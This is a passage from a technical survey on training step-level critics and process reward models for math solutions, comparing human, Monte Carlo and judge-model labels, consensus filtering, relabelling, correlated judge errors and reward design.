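*DeepCritic* tests step labels on a critic that writes out its reasoning. Yang and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose critiques mostly repeated the solver's argument and agreed with it. To train it to question solutions more, they had the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge PRM800K solutions one step at a time, then re-examine each step, either by a different method or by looking for faults in its first critique. They kept a solution only if the second judgments matched the human labels on every step, and had the larger model merge the two critiques into one.

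This produced about 4,500 long critiques. They covered 4,100 wrong steps, including 565 that the large model had at first accepted and caught only when it checked again. Fine-tuning the small model on the critiques raised its average F1 from 34.1 to 54.1 across six test sets, four of them from *ProcessBench*.

The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning in two separate runs. The critic trained on 40,700 examples from PRM800K reached an average F1 of 67.1 on *ProcessBench*, and the one trained on 14,200 examples with automatic Monte Carlo labels reached 63.5.

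| Problem set | First errors found: critiques only | Automatic labels | Human labels | Sound solutions passed: critiques only | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.5% | 56.5% | 60.9% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| MATH | 47.0% | 57.4% | 64.3% | 87.7% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 30.2% | 45.8% | 48.0% | 75.1% | 64.3% | 71.0% |

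On the two hardest sets, the critic trained on automatic labels found nearly as many errors as the critic trained on human labels, but it raised more false alarms. It flagged 36% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 29% for the critic trained on human labels and 25% before reinforcement learning.

The whole gap can't be credited to human judgment, because the training sets also differ in size and content. The human-labelled set is almost three times as large. It contains GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems, while the automatic set contains solutions by three small Qwen2.5 models to grade-school, MATH and Olympiad problems. One of the six test sets comes from PRM800K, the source of the human labels. PRM800K's training data also include 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, which *ProcessBench* draws on, so the critic trained on human labels may have seen some of the test problems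 in training. The F1 gap on MATH is 7.0 points, about twice the gap on the other three *ProcessBench* sets. The other run also used some human labels, since both runs started from the same 4,500 critiques.

How the automatic data treats right-answer solutions matters more here than the 3.6-point difference. Yang and colleagues describe no error label for right-answer solutions that failed their test of fresh completions, so they presumably dropped those solutions from the data. Doing so would remove some flawed positives, mainly those in which the solver was lucky, but the marble solution passes the test and stays in.

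In the automatic data, every solution with a right answer has the target −1, so a critic can earn full reward on these solutions by passing them all. The filter makes the labels more accurate but never rewards the critic for finding an error behind a right answer. It may also explain some of the false alarms. A sound solution to a hard problem often fails the test only because the solver can't finish it. Most of the remaining solutions to hard problems are therefore flawed, and a critic could learn to treat difficulty as a sign of error.

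*Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) describes a critic with a similar gap in its training data. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored each step, and the researchers labelled the first step below 0.8 as the error. They then discarded any solution whose step scores conflicted with its overall correctness. This removed every flawed positive (a solution with flawed reasoning but a right final answer) that the reward model recognised, so the critic could not learn to flag one from the 5,760 examples that remained.

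### A critic trained only on right answers

Ding and colleagues instead trained a critic entirely on solutions with right answers. They had Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters solve problems from DAPO-Math and kept the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. They then ran Qwen3-32B three times on each solution to find the first error, and kept the solution only if all three runs gave the same result, including the position of any error. The resulting dataset, FAPO-Critic-85K, includes both flawed and sound solutions.

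Every solution in the set has the right answer, so the critic can't tell flawed solutions from sound ones by checking the answer, even with the reference answer in its prompt.

The reward has a part for the verdict and a part for the location:

reward = +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, minus |predicted step − true step| / *n* if the critic correctly flags a flawed positive

where *n* is the number of steps. Take a solution with eight steps and an error at step 3.

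| Critic's answer | Verdict | Location penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at step 3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error at step 5 | +1 | 2/8 | 0.75 |
| Error at step 8 | +1 | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| No error | −1 | none | −1 |

Flagging a flawed positive always earns more than missing it, even if the critic points to the wrong step, so the critic is less cautious than it would be under a reward for the exact index. If its expected location error is a quarter of the solution's length, flagging is the better choice once *u* exceeds 0.53. The partial credit also reduces the effect of small labelling mistakes, because a critic that names the true error one step away from the labelled one loses only 1/*n*. However, a critic can still earn most of the reward by flagging a correct step near the real error.

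The critic started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and ended up slightly ahead of the much larger model that had labelled its data.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 on FlawedPositiveBench | Average F1 on *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| The same model after training | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, source of the labels | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8 | 82.0 |

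The critic already caught nearly all flawed positives before training, and afterwards it caught somewhat fewer. It learned to flag fewer sound solutions. Assuming 31% of the benchmark's solutions are flawed, its false-alarm rate fell from about 19% to 6%. The gain on *ProcessBench* is notable because half of the solutions in that benchmark have wrong answers, and the critic was trained only on solutions with right answers.

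Ding and colleagues also trained the same model with the verdict reward alone, to test whether the location penalty helps. They show the result only as training curves, without printed scores, so it is hard to say how many of the 8.2 points gained on FlawedPositiveBench come from the penalty. Both versions learned from Qwen3-32B's labels, so the experiment compares two ways of using step annotations and does not include a critic trained on the answer key.

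The researchers then used the critic to penalise a 32-billion-parameter solver during training when it reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On AIME 2024 problems, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was 7.1%, compared with 15.5% for a solver trained without the penalty, and accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 38.9%. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning and had also produced the critic's labels, so the difference in flawed reasoning partly measures how well the solver had adapted to that model. A human check of 20 right answers from each solver found two flawed ones with the penalty and four without, which is consistent with Qwen3-32B's judgments, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive.

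### People as annotators

Labeling hard mathematics takes experts a lot of time. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step labels on solutions to very difficult problems, annotators marked each step and three rounds of reviewers checked their work. This took more than 500 hours, and most of the annotators had advanced graduate training in mathematics. The proof benchmark *QEDBENCH* (2026) needed 48 evaluators and over 1,000 hours, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disputes.

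Even then, the experts often disagree about the reasoning. Graders for *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the logic was incorrect in only 66.7%. The sample was only 18 questions, but the gap resembles the one between the two reviews of the physics solutions.

Some of this disagreement is about how serious a fault is, and annotators can record severity separately. The *QEDBENCH* scale gives 0.25 to a proof with a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 to one with an oversight in the exposition. With labels like these, a developer can decide later whether the critic should object to oversights in exposition, without having the solutions reread.

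### Models as annotators

A judge model costs much less, but the critic also learns the judge's mistakes. One common mistake is pedantry, such as objecting to unsimplified fractions. Ding and colleagues blame pedantry for the low precision of many models on FlawedPositiveBench. Suppose a solver correctly reduces 16/64 to 4/16 and then to 1/4. A pedantic judge may mark the first reduction as an error because 4/16 isn't in lowest terms, and a critic trained on that label is rewarded for marking it as an error too.

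Increasing model size alone doesn't fix this. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had a precision of 74.3% on the benchmark, below the 76.6% of the 7-billion-parameter version.

Whether a judge improves on the answer key depends on how common flawed positives are. Qwen3-32B catches 90.8% of them on FlawedPositiveBench and wrongly flags about 7% of sound solutions. If 30 of every 100 right-answer solutions are flawed, the answer key mislabels all 30. The judge would miss about 3 and wrongly flag about 5, for 8 wrong labels in total. If only 5 in 100 are flawed, the answer key mislabels 5 and the judge about 7. The two are equally accurate when

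*f* = *q* / (*c* + *q*) = 0.07 / (0.908 + 0.07) = 7%,

where *f* is the flawed-positive rate, *c* is the share of flawed solutions that the judge catches and *q* is its false-alarm rate. Below that rate, the judge adds more errors than it removes. The calculation assumes that *c* and *q* are the same on easy and hard problems, which they probably aren't, so a developer should measure them at each level of difficulty.

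Some apparent false alarms identify real errors that people missed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases in which a model rejected a proof that human annotators had accepted. Most rejections by GPT-5 mini and stronger models identified critical errors. Many smaller models, however, raised a large number of unwarranted objections. A developer who finds a strong judge disagreeing with the human labels should therefore read a sample of the disputed solutions before deciding which to trust.

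Strong judges also miss errors, particularly on problems that are hard for them. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two difficult problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments helped. Repeated sampling, including the three passes in FAPO, filters out mistakes that a model makes occasionally but not those it makes every time.

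Requiring unanimity also means rejecting some valid proofs. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones on 600 university-level items. The model read each proof eight times and labeled it "accept" only if no reading found an error. People rejected 8.7% of the proofs labeled "accept" and accepted 18.1% of the rest. Where seven of the eight readings had found no error, people accepted 68.4%. These cases were about 8% of the whole collection but roughly half of the proofs that the model wrongly rejected.

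Judges have one clear advantage over Monte Carlo labels, which depend on whether a solver can finish the problem. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct unfinished stretches of wrong-answer solutions and measured how often it could continue to the right answer and how many of the errors it flagged were real, according to a second model that had the reference answer. Across groups of solutions, its success at continuing ranged from 7% to 93%, while the share of its flags that were valid stayed between 73% and 81%. Its flags were about as reliable where it usually failed to reach the right answer as where it usually succeeded. The test did not measure how many errors the model overlooked. Developers can also combine the two kinds of label and keep only the examples on which they agree.

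### Where to spend a small annotation budget

A developer who can pay for only a few hundred expert readings should probably use most of them on right-answer solutions to hard problems. An expert may overturn the answer key's verdict on a right-answer solution, but can add only the location of the error to a wrong-answer solution, which the key already marks correctly. At the *ProcessBench* rates, reading 200 right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems would correct about 104 labels, compared with about 7 for 200 right-answer solutions to grade-school problems.

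This advice is an inference from those rates. None of the studies described here tests which way of placing annotations produces the critic that best catches flawed positives, and the closest evidence favours annotating mainly convincing wrong-answer solutions instead. Lightman and colleagues, using a large reward model in place of human labellers, estimated that this made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. But they scored the trained models by how often they picked a solution with the right final answer, so a model earned no credit for noticing a flawed positive.

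*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) selected solutions by uncertainty instead. The researchers started with a partly trained process reward model, picked the solutions with its most uncertain predictions from a pool of more than a million, and had a strong reasoning model label them. The resulting model scored 75.0 on *ProcessBench* for an estimated 6% of the annotation cost. A developer could combine the two ideas by taking right-answer solutions to hard problems and sending annotators those on which the current critic is uncertain. However, a critic that already treats right answers as a sign of sound reasoning won't be uncertain about many flawed positives, so some of the budget should go to solutions chosen at random.

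How the developer handles the unread solutions matters as much as which ones the experts read. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 flawed solutions with right answers, and the experts relabel 200 of them. If the critic can't tell which ones they read, flagging such a solution earns at most 0.2 on average and passing it earns 0.8, so training still teaches the critic not to flag flaws. The developer needs to remove most of the unread right-answer solutions to hard problems, or the wrong labels will outnumber the corrected ones. Right-answer solutions to easy problems can keep the answer key's label, which is rarely wrong there. The developer should also keep the solutions that the experts confirm are sound, because without them every hard problem in the set would come with a flawed solution.

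On hard problems, annotators will also disagree most about where the error is. If they all call a solution flawed but name different steps, the developer can still use the verdict and leave out the location penalty for that solution. Discarding the solution would lose one of the few examples that reward the critic for objecting to flawed reasoning when the final answer is right.

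## Filtering and relabelling by agreement between judges

Consensus filtering, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in January 2025, discards solutions if Monte Carlo labelling and a judge model disagree about where the first error is. Monte Carlo labels can be wrong because a solver recovers from a bad step or makes a mistake after a good one, while a judge model can misread the step. If both methods place the first error at the same step, they are probably right.

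### Keeping only the solutions on which two methods agree

The procedure has four steps.

1. Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math solvers write six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems with known answers.
2. A solver finishes each solution eight times from every step. A step counts as wrong only if all eight completions fail, and the earliest such step gives one first-error index.
3. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the same solution paragraph by paragraph and stops at the first error it finds. This gives a second index.
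4. The developer keeps the solution if the two indices match and discards it if they don't.

In a trial on 860,000 solutions, the filter kept about 40%. A process reward model trained on these scored far better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. In a larger run, the filter cut 3 million examples to 1.5 million, and models trained on the filtered data were again better.

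The marble solution is a flawed positive. All eight completions from step 2 end in 1/4, so the Monte Carlo index is −1. If the judge catches the false cancellation, the indices differ and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses it, the indices match and the filter keeps the solution with the cancellation marked correct. Either way, the critic never sees an example in which flagging the cancellation is right. For errors that leave the final answer correct, the Monte Carlo labels add no protection, because the filter removes only solutions whose mistakes the judge would have caught alone.

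A flawed positive can stay in the data, correctly labelled as containing an error, if the original solver reached the right answer by luck. If each completion from the bad step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the solution is kept if the judge identifies the same step. At a 30% chance, all eight fail only 6% of the time.

### The released models

Zhang and colleagues trained two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, on the 1.5 million filtered examples. On the flawed positives in *ProcessBench*, the smaller model identified the faulty step in 53.9% of cases and the larger one in 58.1%. These rates are 56% and 66% if every solution counts equally. The models' average F1 scores on the whole benchmark were 73.5 and 78.3.

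Subtracting the flawed positives from the published totals, as before, shows how often each model found the first error in wrong-answer solutions.

| Problem set | 7B: wrong answers | 7B: flawed positives | 72B: wrong answers | 72B: flawed positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68% | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| OlympiadBench | 58% | 48% | 70% | 63% |
| Omni-MATH | 55% | 56% | 65% | 64% |

The models detect flawed reasoning as well when the final answer is right as when it is wrong, apart from a modest gap on OlympiadBench. They do this without flagging everything. On Omni-MATH, the 7B model wrongly flags 17% of sound solutions. The model trained on human labels from the same starting point wrongly flags 14%, but it finds half as many solutions with flawed reasoning and right final answers.

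Not all of this can be credited to the filter. The released models were trained on almost six times as many examples as the human-labelled one, covering a much wider range of problems. Some of the other open models in the comparison start from Llama instead of Qwen, and the 72B model is ten times the size of most of the models it is compared with.

The smaller trial better shows what filtering does by itself. In it, training on the filtered data worked about as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels, which gave an F1 of 46.5. The released 7B model scored 27 points higher, but it used about four times as much filtered data, with solutions from a wider mix of solvers. The published comparisons don't separate these two effects.

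The 7B model also outscored its judge, which got 61.2 on *ProcessBench*. So a model can do better than the judge that checked its training data, at least when a second method has removed some of the judge's mistakes.

### Filtering outcome labels: an example

The same idea works for a critic that gives one verdict per solution, with the answer key as one labeller and a judge model as the other. For example, a set of 1,000 right-answer solutions might contain 320 flawed ones. The judge from the audit example catches 60% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

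| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 192 | 68 | 260 |
| Judge passes it | 128 | 612 | 740 |

Filtering keeps the 740 solutions that the judge passes, all labelled "sound", but 128 of them (17%) are flawed. It drops the other 260, of which 74% are flawed. The developer could instead relabel those 260 as "flawed". This would keep the examples of flawed reasoning, but 68 of the new labels (26%) would be wrong.

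Filtering looks slightly better when measured by wrong labels, at 17% against 20% for the relabelled set as a whole. The comparison comes out differently when measured by reward, and the next table shows the share of the available reward that three critics would collect on these solutions.

| Labels | Critic that passes every right answer | Critic that judges reasoning perfectly | Critic that copies the judge |
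|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 100% | 68% | 74% |
| Filtered | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Relabelled | 74% | 80% | 100% |

Filtering removes 60% of the cases in which the reward penalises a correct objection. But a critic that passes every solution with a right answer still gets full marks, and the reward never favours flagging an error in the right-answer solutions that remain. Training on this reward is therefore less likely to erode the critic's existing ability to find errors in these solutions, but it doesn't teach the critic anything new about them. With relabelling, a perfect judge of reasoning scores higher than a critic that reads only the answer.

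That reversal needs a judge that catches more than half of the flaws. If *f* is the flawed-positive rate and *c* the share of flaws that the judge catches, the perfect judge's lead over the critic that passes everything is

*fc* − *f*(1 − *c*) = *f*(2*c* − 1).

The judge's false alarms don't affect the comparison between the first two critics, because both pass every sound solution and lose the same amount of reward on those the judge wrongly flagged. They do affect the third critic, which gets the highest reward of the three by copying the judge.

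The quality of the new labels also depends on the problems' flawed-positive rate. With the same judge, only 24% of the relabelled solutions would really be flawed at a rate of 5%, compared with 87% at the Omni-MATH rate of 51.8%. This is another reason to keep the answer key's labels on easy problems.

A very strict judge is a poor choice for relabelling, even if it misses few flaws. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to catch errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A judge with that false-alarm rate would get 44% of the new labels in the example wrong, even if it caught every flaw. The researchers had to search for a combination of prompts that raised fewer false alarms and kept most of the error detection.

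Filtering and relabelling both work better with a better judge. With Qwen3-32B, which has an estimated catch rate of 90.8% and false-alarm rate of about 7%, as calculated earlier, 4% of the filtered labels and 14% of the new labels would be wrong. It achieved those rates with the reference answer in its prompt, which a developer with an answer key can also provide.

The 860,000-solution trial is close to a direct comparison of filtering and relabelling. Training on the full set with the judge's labels amounts to relabelling, because it keeps the judge's objections to right-answer solutions. Training on the filtered set drops those objections. The two gave similar overall scores, but these don't show whether one did better on flawed positives.

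Ding and colleagues combined the options in their critic's training data, which keep Qwen3-32B's objections to right-answer solutions except where its three runs disagreed.

### How much the remaining wrong labels hurt

The 17% of wrong labels left after filtering may do limited damage. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) deliberately added mislabelled solutions. They trained a process reward model, starting from Qwen3-4B, with one label per solution. At each step, the model estimates the probability that the solution has gone wrong by then. Its prediction for the whole solution is a weighted average of these estimates that favours the highest ones.

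Their clean training set had 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them flawed according to the human labels. The researchers replaced between 5% and 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones labelled "sound". Average F1 on *ProcessBench* fell from 64.3 with clean labels to 62.4 at 5% and 62.0 at 20%. The score at 15% was higher than at 5%, so some of the decline may be ordinary variation between training runs.

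This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well outcome labels work. Few solutions in PRM800K have the right answer, so most of the planted solutions probably had wrong answers. A model trained on them can't learn to excuse errors whenever the answer is right, because the wrong labels don't follow that pattern, whereas flawed positives left over from filtering all do. The test also doesn't score flawed positives separately.

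In the same experiments, the model trained on clean labels for whole solutions did nearly as well as one trained on human labels for every step of those solutions. A relabelled solution may therefore be useful even when judges can't agree on where the error is.

### Why filtered models still catch flawed positives

Filtering removes most of the examples in which a critic should object to a solution with a right final answer. Yet the models that Zhang and colleagues released catch these flawed positives about as well as they catch other flawed solutions. There is evidence for part of the explanation.

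The earlier comparison of models trained on human and Math-Shepherd labels suggests that labels marking bad steps as correct do more harm than a shortage of examples in which flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. Filtering removes many of these wrong labels, so it can help even though it doesn't add any of those examples.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. Lucky solutions, in which all eight completions failed, may have supplied enough correctly labelled flawed positives to matter, but nobody has published a count. The large amount of data may also have made the models better at finding errors of every kind.

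Another reason could be that process reward models score a step using only the text up to that step, so they score the cancellation in step 2 before the final answer appears in step 3. They can accept the error because of the answer only if they work the answer out themselves. A written critic is given the whole solution, including the answer, before it produces a verdict. If this difference matters, a written critic trained on filtered outcome labels could learn to accept solutions because their answers are right, in a way that the released models did not. Training a written critic with and without the discarded flawed positives, labelled by the judge, would test this.

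### Rechecking the completions that succeed

Discarding half of the data is wasteful, and Xie and colleagues (2026) try to repair the labels instead. They mainly target bad steps that are labelled "correct" because the solver later fixes them.

1. A solver writes eight completions from each step, and a program records which ones reach the right answer.
2. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads each successful completion and decides whether a later step explicitly corrects the step in question. If one does, the completion counts as a failure for that step.
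3. The step gets the label 1 if any success remains and 0 otherwise. A process reward model trains on these labels.
4. The trained model scores every step in its own training data. If the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. The model then trains again, and the process repeats with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The judge corrects the labels of bad steps that look good. If a bad step has two successes out of eight, and both completions succeeded because they corrected the error, its label changes from 1 to 0. Repeated training mostly corrects the labels of good steps that look bad. A valid step on a hard problem may have the label 0 because all eight completions failed. If the trained model gives that step 0.8, the gap exceeds 0.3 and the label becomes 0.8.

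The first three models in the table learned from the same 128,000 solutions.

| Training labels | Average *ProcessBench* F1 | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 13% | 55% |
| After rechecking completions | 44.3 | 21% | 56% |
| After rechecking and repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 33% | 62% |
| Consensus filtering, 1.5 million examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 73.5 | 55% | 83% |

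Each stage brings a large gain, though the final model still flags 38% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with the filtered model mainly to the amount of data. Their own model's F1 on MATH rose from 44.6 to 64.6 as they increased the training set from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions, but that doesn't show it would keep rising with another tenfold increase.

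The repaired labels still contain many errors. For solutions completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the solver behind the training data, the repair raised agreement with human step labels from 66.5% to 69.3%. The largest improvement, from 61.0% to 71.0%, came with a different solver and a 14-billion-parameter judge. Some of the remaining disagreements are errors in the human labels, but many are probably not. The remaining errors matter for the last step of the method, which assumes that a label is more likely to be wrong if the model's prediction strongly disagrees with it. If the model has learned a systematic error from its labels, its predictions will match the bad labels and may override good ones.

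In one example about the prime factors of 10101, the solver treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and so gets the wrong answer. The model trained on raw Monte Carlo labels gave this step a score of 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8.

The method would work less well on the marble solution. The judge would find no correction in its completions, which simply state the answer 1/4, so the false cancellation would keep the label 1. Repeated training could lower that label only if the model had learned from other solutions, such as one with 16/65, that cancelling digits is invalid. The published results don't separate flawed positives from other errors, so it is unclear how often this happens.

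Other repairs to automatic labels have similar limits. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in Monte Carlo labels to the weakness of the solver that writes the completions, and adjusts the labels using the confidence of the model that generated the data. Jia and colleagues tried this adjustment on Math-Shepherd's data with a 7-billion-parameter model and got an average F1 of 29.1, compared with 27.8 for the unadjusted labels.

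*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that a "correct" label is least reliable when it rests on very few successful completions. A developer who discarded those labels first would still keep the false cancellation, because all eight of its completions succeeded and it would look like one of the most reliable steps in the set.

*DC-W2S* (2026), which deals with reasoning in biology, gives each step label a weight between 0 and 1 based on how much several weak labelling models agree. Doubtful examples can then count for less, rather than being either kept in full or discarded. The method still depends on the labelling models disagreeing when they are wrong.

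### Judges with the same blind spots

In the worked example, one judge missed 128 of the 320 flawed solutions. A second judge with the same error rates would miss 51 of those 128 if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If both judges failed on the same solutions, the second judge would catch none of the 128.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this kind of overlap for nine language models on a text-classification task. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

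effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Errors in checking mathematics may be more or less correlated than that, but the figure gives an idea of how much a second judge helps. Suppose the developer relabels a solution "flawed" if both judges flag it, keeps the label "sound" if both pass it, and drops the solution if they disagree.

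| | One judge | Two judges, independent errors | Two judges, correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled "flawed" | 260 | 122 | 176 |
| Share of these that are flawed | 74% | 94% | 83% |
| Kept as "sound" | 740 | 602 | 656 |
| Share of these that are flawed | 17% | 9% | 12% |
| Dropped | 0 | 276 | 168 |

Even with correlated errors, the second judge improves both groups of labels, but by roughly half as much as independence would promise.

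Repeated runs of the same model are a weaker safeguard, because a mistake that the model makes in most runs wins the majority vote and becomes the label. *TRUER* (2026) examined training in which a small solver, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was rewarded according to the majority vote among its own answers. Late in training, 82% of the remaining reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

Models from one family may also judge each other too leniently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. The solvers, the completing models and the judge in the original consensus filter were all Qwen models. The finding concerns wrong answers, but a judge probably also sometimes accepts a bad step it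 would have made itself when the final answer is right.

Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a second type of automated grader on tasks with written marking criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the other grader's confident errors, even when they had more room to reason. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters. If the human raters disagreed, some of the judgements counted as errors may not have been wrong.

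*Theoria* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a method that rewrites a solution as a series of explicit changes and checks whether each one is justified. It compares this method with two judges that read the whole argument at once. Each pair of methods shared between 14% and 36% of the errors that either made. At least one method was wrong in 15 cases, and in 13 of these at least one other was right. But with error rates this low, independent errors would overlap by less than 8%, so these judges also tend to make some of the same mistakes. Fifteen cases are few to draw conclusions from.

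The errors that judges jointly miss are concentrated in certain types. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), faulty reasoning and structural gaps, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that two verifiers both accepted. One of the verifiers, GPT-5.5, seldom made such errors in its own proofs but overlooked them in others'.

In two examples from *Hard2Verify*, another model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a general claim that the solver had proved for only one input and a proof by cases that left out a case. Skipped checks like these were the most common fault that Mang and colleagues found in right-answer solutions. A judge may therefore catch a smaller share of flawed positives than its score on errors in general suggests.

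Agreement between judges is stronger evidence when they name the same error than when they find none. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve the same problems independently. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH problems and 4.0% of OlympiadBench problems, but on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the limited number of options, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide. A verdict has only two options, so two judges that both miss an error always agree, whereas two that both report an error that isn't there in an eight-step solution will often pick different steps.

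A developer who relabels should therefore ask each judge which step is wrong, and trust a new "flawed" label more if the judges name the same step. Having several models solve the problem, as Liu does, can't replace this check, because their solutions would only confirm that the marble answer is 1/4.

Before paying for a second judge, a developer can use the solutions from the audit to test how many of the first judge's misses it catches. This matters whatever the second judge's overall accuracy. In the audit example, the first judge missed 16 of 40 flawed solutions. If the second judge catches 8 of those 16, its estimated catch rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. To find enough misses for a reliable comparison, the developer would need to have people read more right-answer solutions to hard problems.

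## Changing the reward instead of the label

A developer who can't pay for new labels, or doesn't trust the available judges, can keep the answer key and change how the critic earns its reward. The marble solution keeps its label of "sound", but the developer can change how much reward the critic loses by flagging it, and whether the critic loses any more for a false alarm on a solution that really is sound.

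### Paying more for flags

With equal rewards, a critic earns more by saying "flawed" only when it thinks the final answer is more likely wrong than right. Yang and colleagues, who normally gave 0.7 for any verdict that matched the answer key, also tried giving 0.8 for flagging a wrong-answer solution and 0.6 for passing a right-answer one. If *p* is again the critic's probability that the answer is right, then

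expected reward for "flawed" = 0.8(1 − *p*)

expected reward for "sound" = 0.6*p*

Flagging now earns more whenever *p* is below 0.8/1.4 = 0.57. In general, the threshold is the reward for a correct flag divided by the sum of the two rewards. To make the critic flag when *p* is 0.9, the developer would need a ratio of 9 to 1 between the reward for a correct flag and the other reward. The marble solution, where the critic may be 99% sure of the answer, would need a ratio of 99 to 1.

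Such ratios produce many false alarms. Suppose a critic finds no error in a solution but can't solve the problem itself, and estimates an 80% chance that the answer is right. With a ratio of 9 to 1, it flags the solution anyway. About four in five of these flags will be on solutions with right answers, many of which also have sound reasoning.

Unequal rewards work better for a critic that reads steps well but can't work out answers. In the earlier example of a solver that is right 80% of the time, *p* is 0.67 when the critic finds an error, so with equal rewards it should not flag the solution. If the critic never misses an error, *p* is close to 1 when it finds none. A ratio of 3 to 1 puts the threshold at 0.75, between the two values, so the critic earns the most by flagging exactly the flawed solutions. The method fails when the critic can check the answer itself, because then an error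 in the reasoning hardly changes *p*.

Yang and colleagues tested both directions with Qwen2.5-7B on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding flags more raised precision and lowered recall, and rewarding passes more did the opposite. This fits the calculation if precision means the share of passed solutions that have right answers, and recall means the share of right-answer solutions that the critic passes. But the answer key also supplied the labels for this test, so catching a flawed positive lowered recall just as a false alarm did. The test therefore can't show whether the extra flags were caught flawed positives or false alarms.

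The training algorithm can also cancel the change in reward. In an ordinary GRPO group, all the critiques judge the same solution, so the rewards are either 0 and 0.6 or 0 and 0.8. GRPO's normalisation removes any linear rescaling of the rewards, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. If three of eight critiques flag the marble solution, the advantages are −1.29 and +0.77 whether a pass earns 1 or 0.6. In the joint training that Yang and colleagues propose, critiques share a group with the model's own solutions, which earn 1 or 0, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 can still have an effect. A developer who trains only a critic should apply the weights after the normalisation, or use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

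### Paying for critiques that help the solver

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding a critique for its effect on the solver. The model revises its solution with the critique in hand, *n* times, and *k* of the revisions reach the right answer. The critic then receives an extra reward on top of the one for its verdict:

extra reward after "sound" = 0.1 × *k*/*n*

extra reward after "flawed" = 0.7 × *k*/*n*

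If every revision of the marble solution ends in 1/4, a critique that passes the solution earns 0.7 for the revision and 0.1 for the verdict, or 0.8 in total. A critique that flags the false cancellation earns only the 0.7 for the revision. The gap between passing and flagging shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1.

Now suppose the solver had correctly divided both numbers by 16, and the critic objects anyway. If the solver keeps its answer of 1/4, this false alarm also earns 0.7. The extra reward depends only on the revised answer, so it raises the reward for a harmless false alarm as much as for a correct objection. The two rewards differ only when a false alarm leads the solver to abandon a right answer. If that happened after 30% of false alarms, they would earn 0.49 on average.

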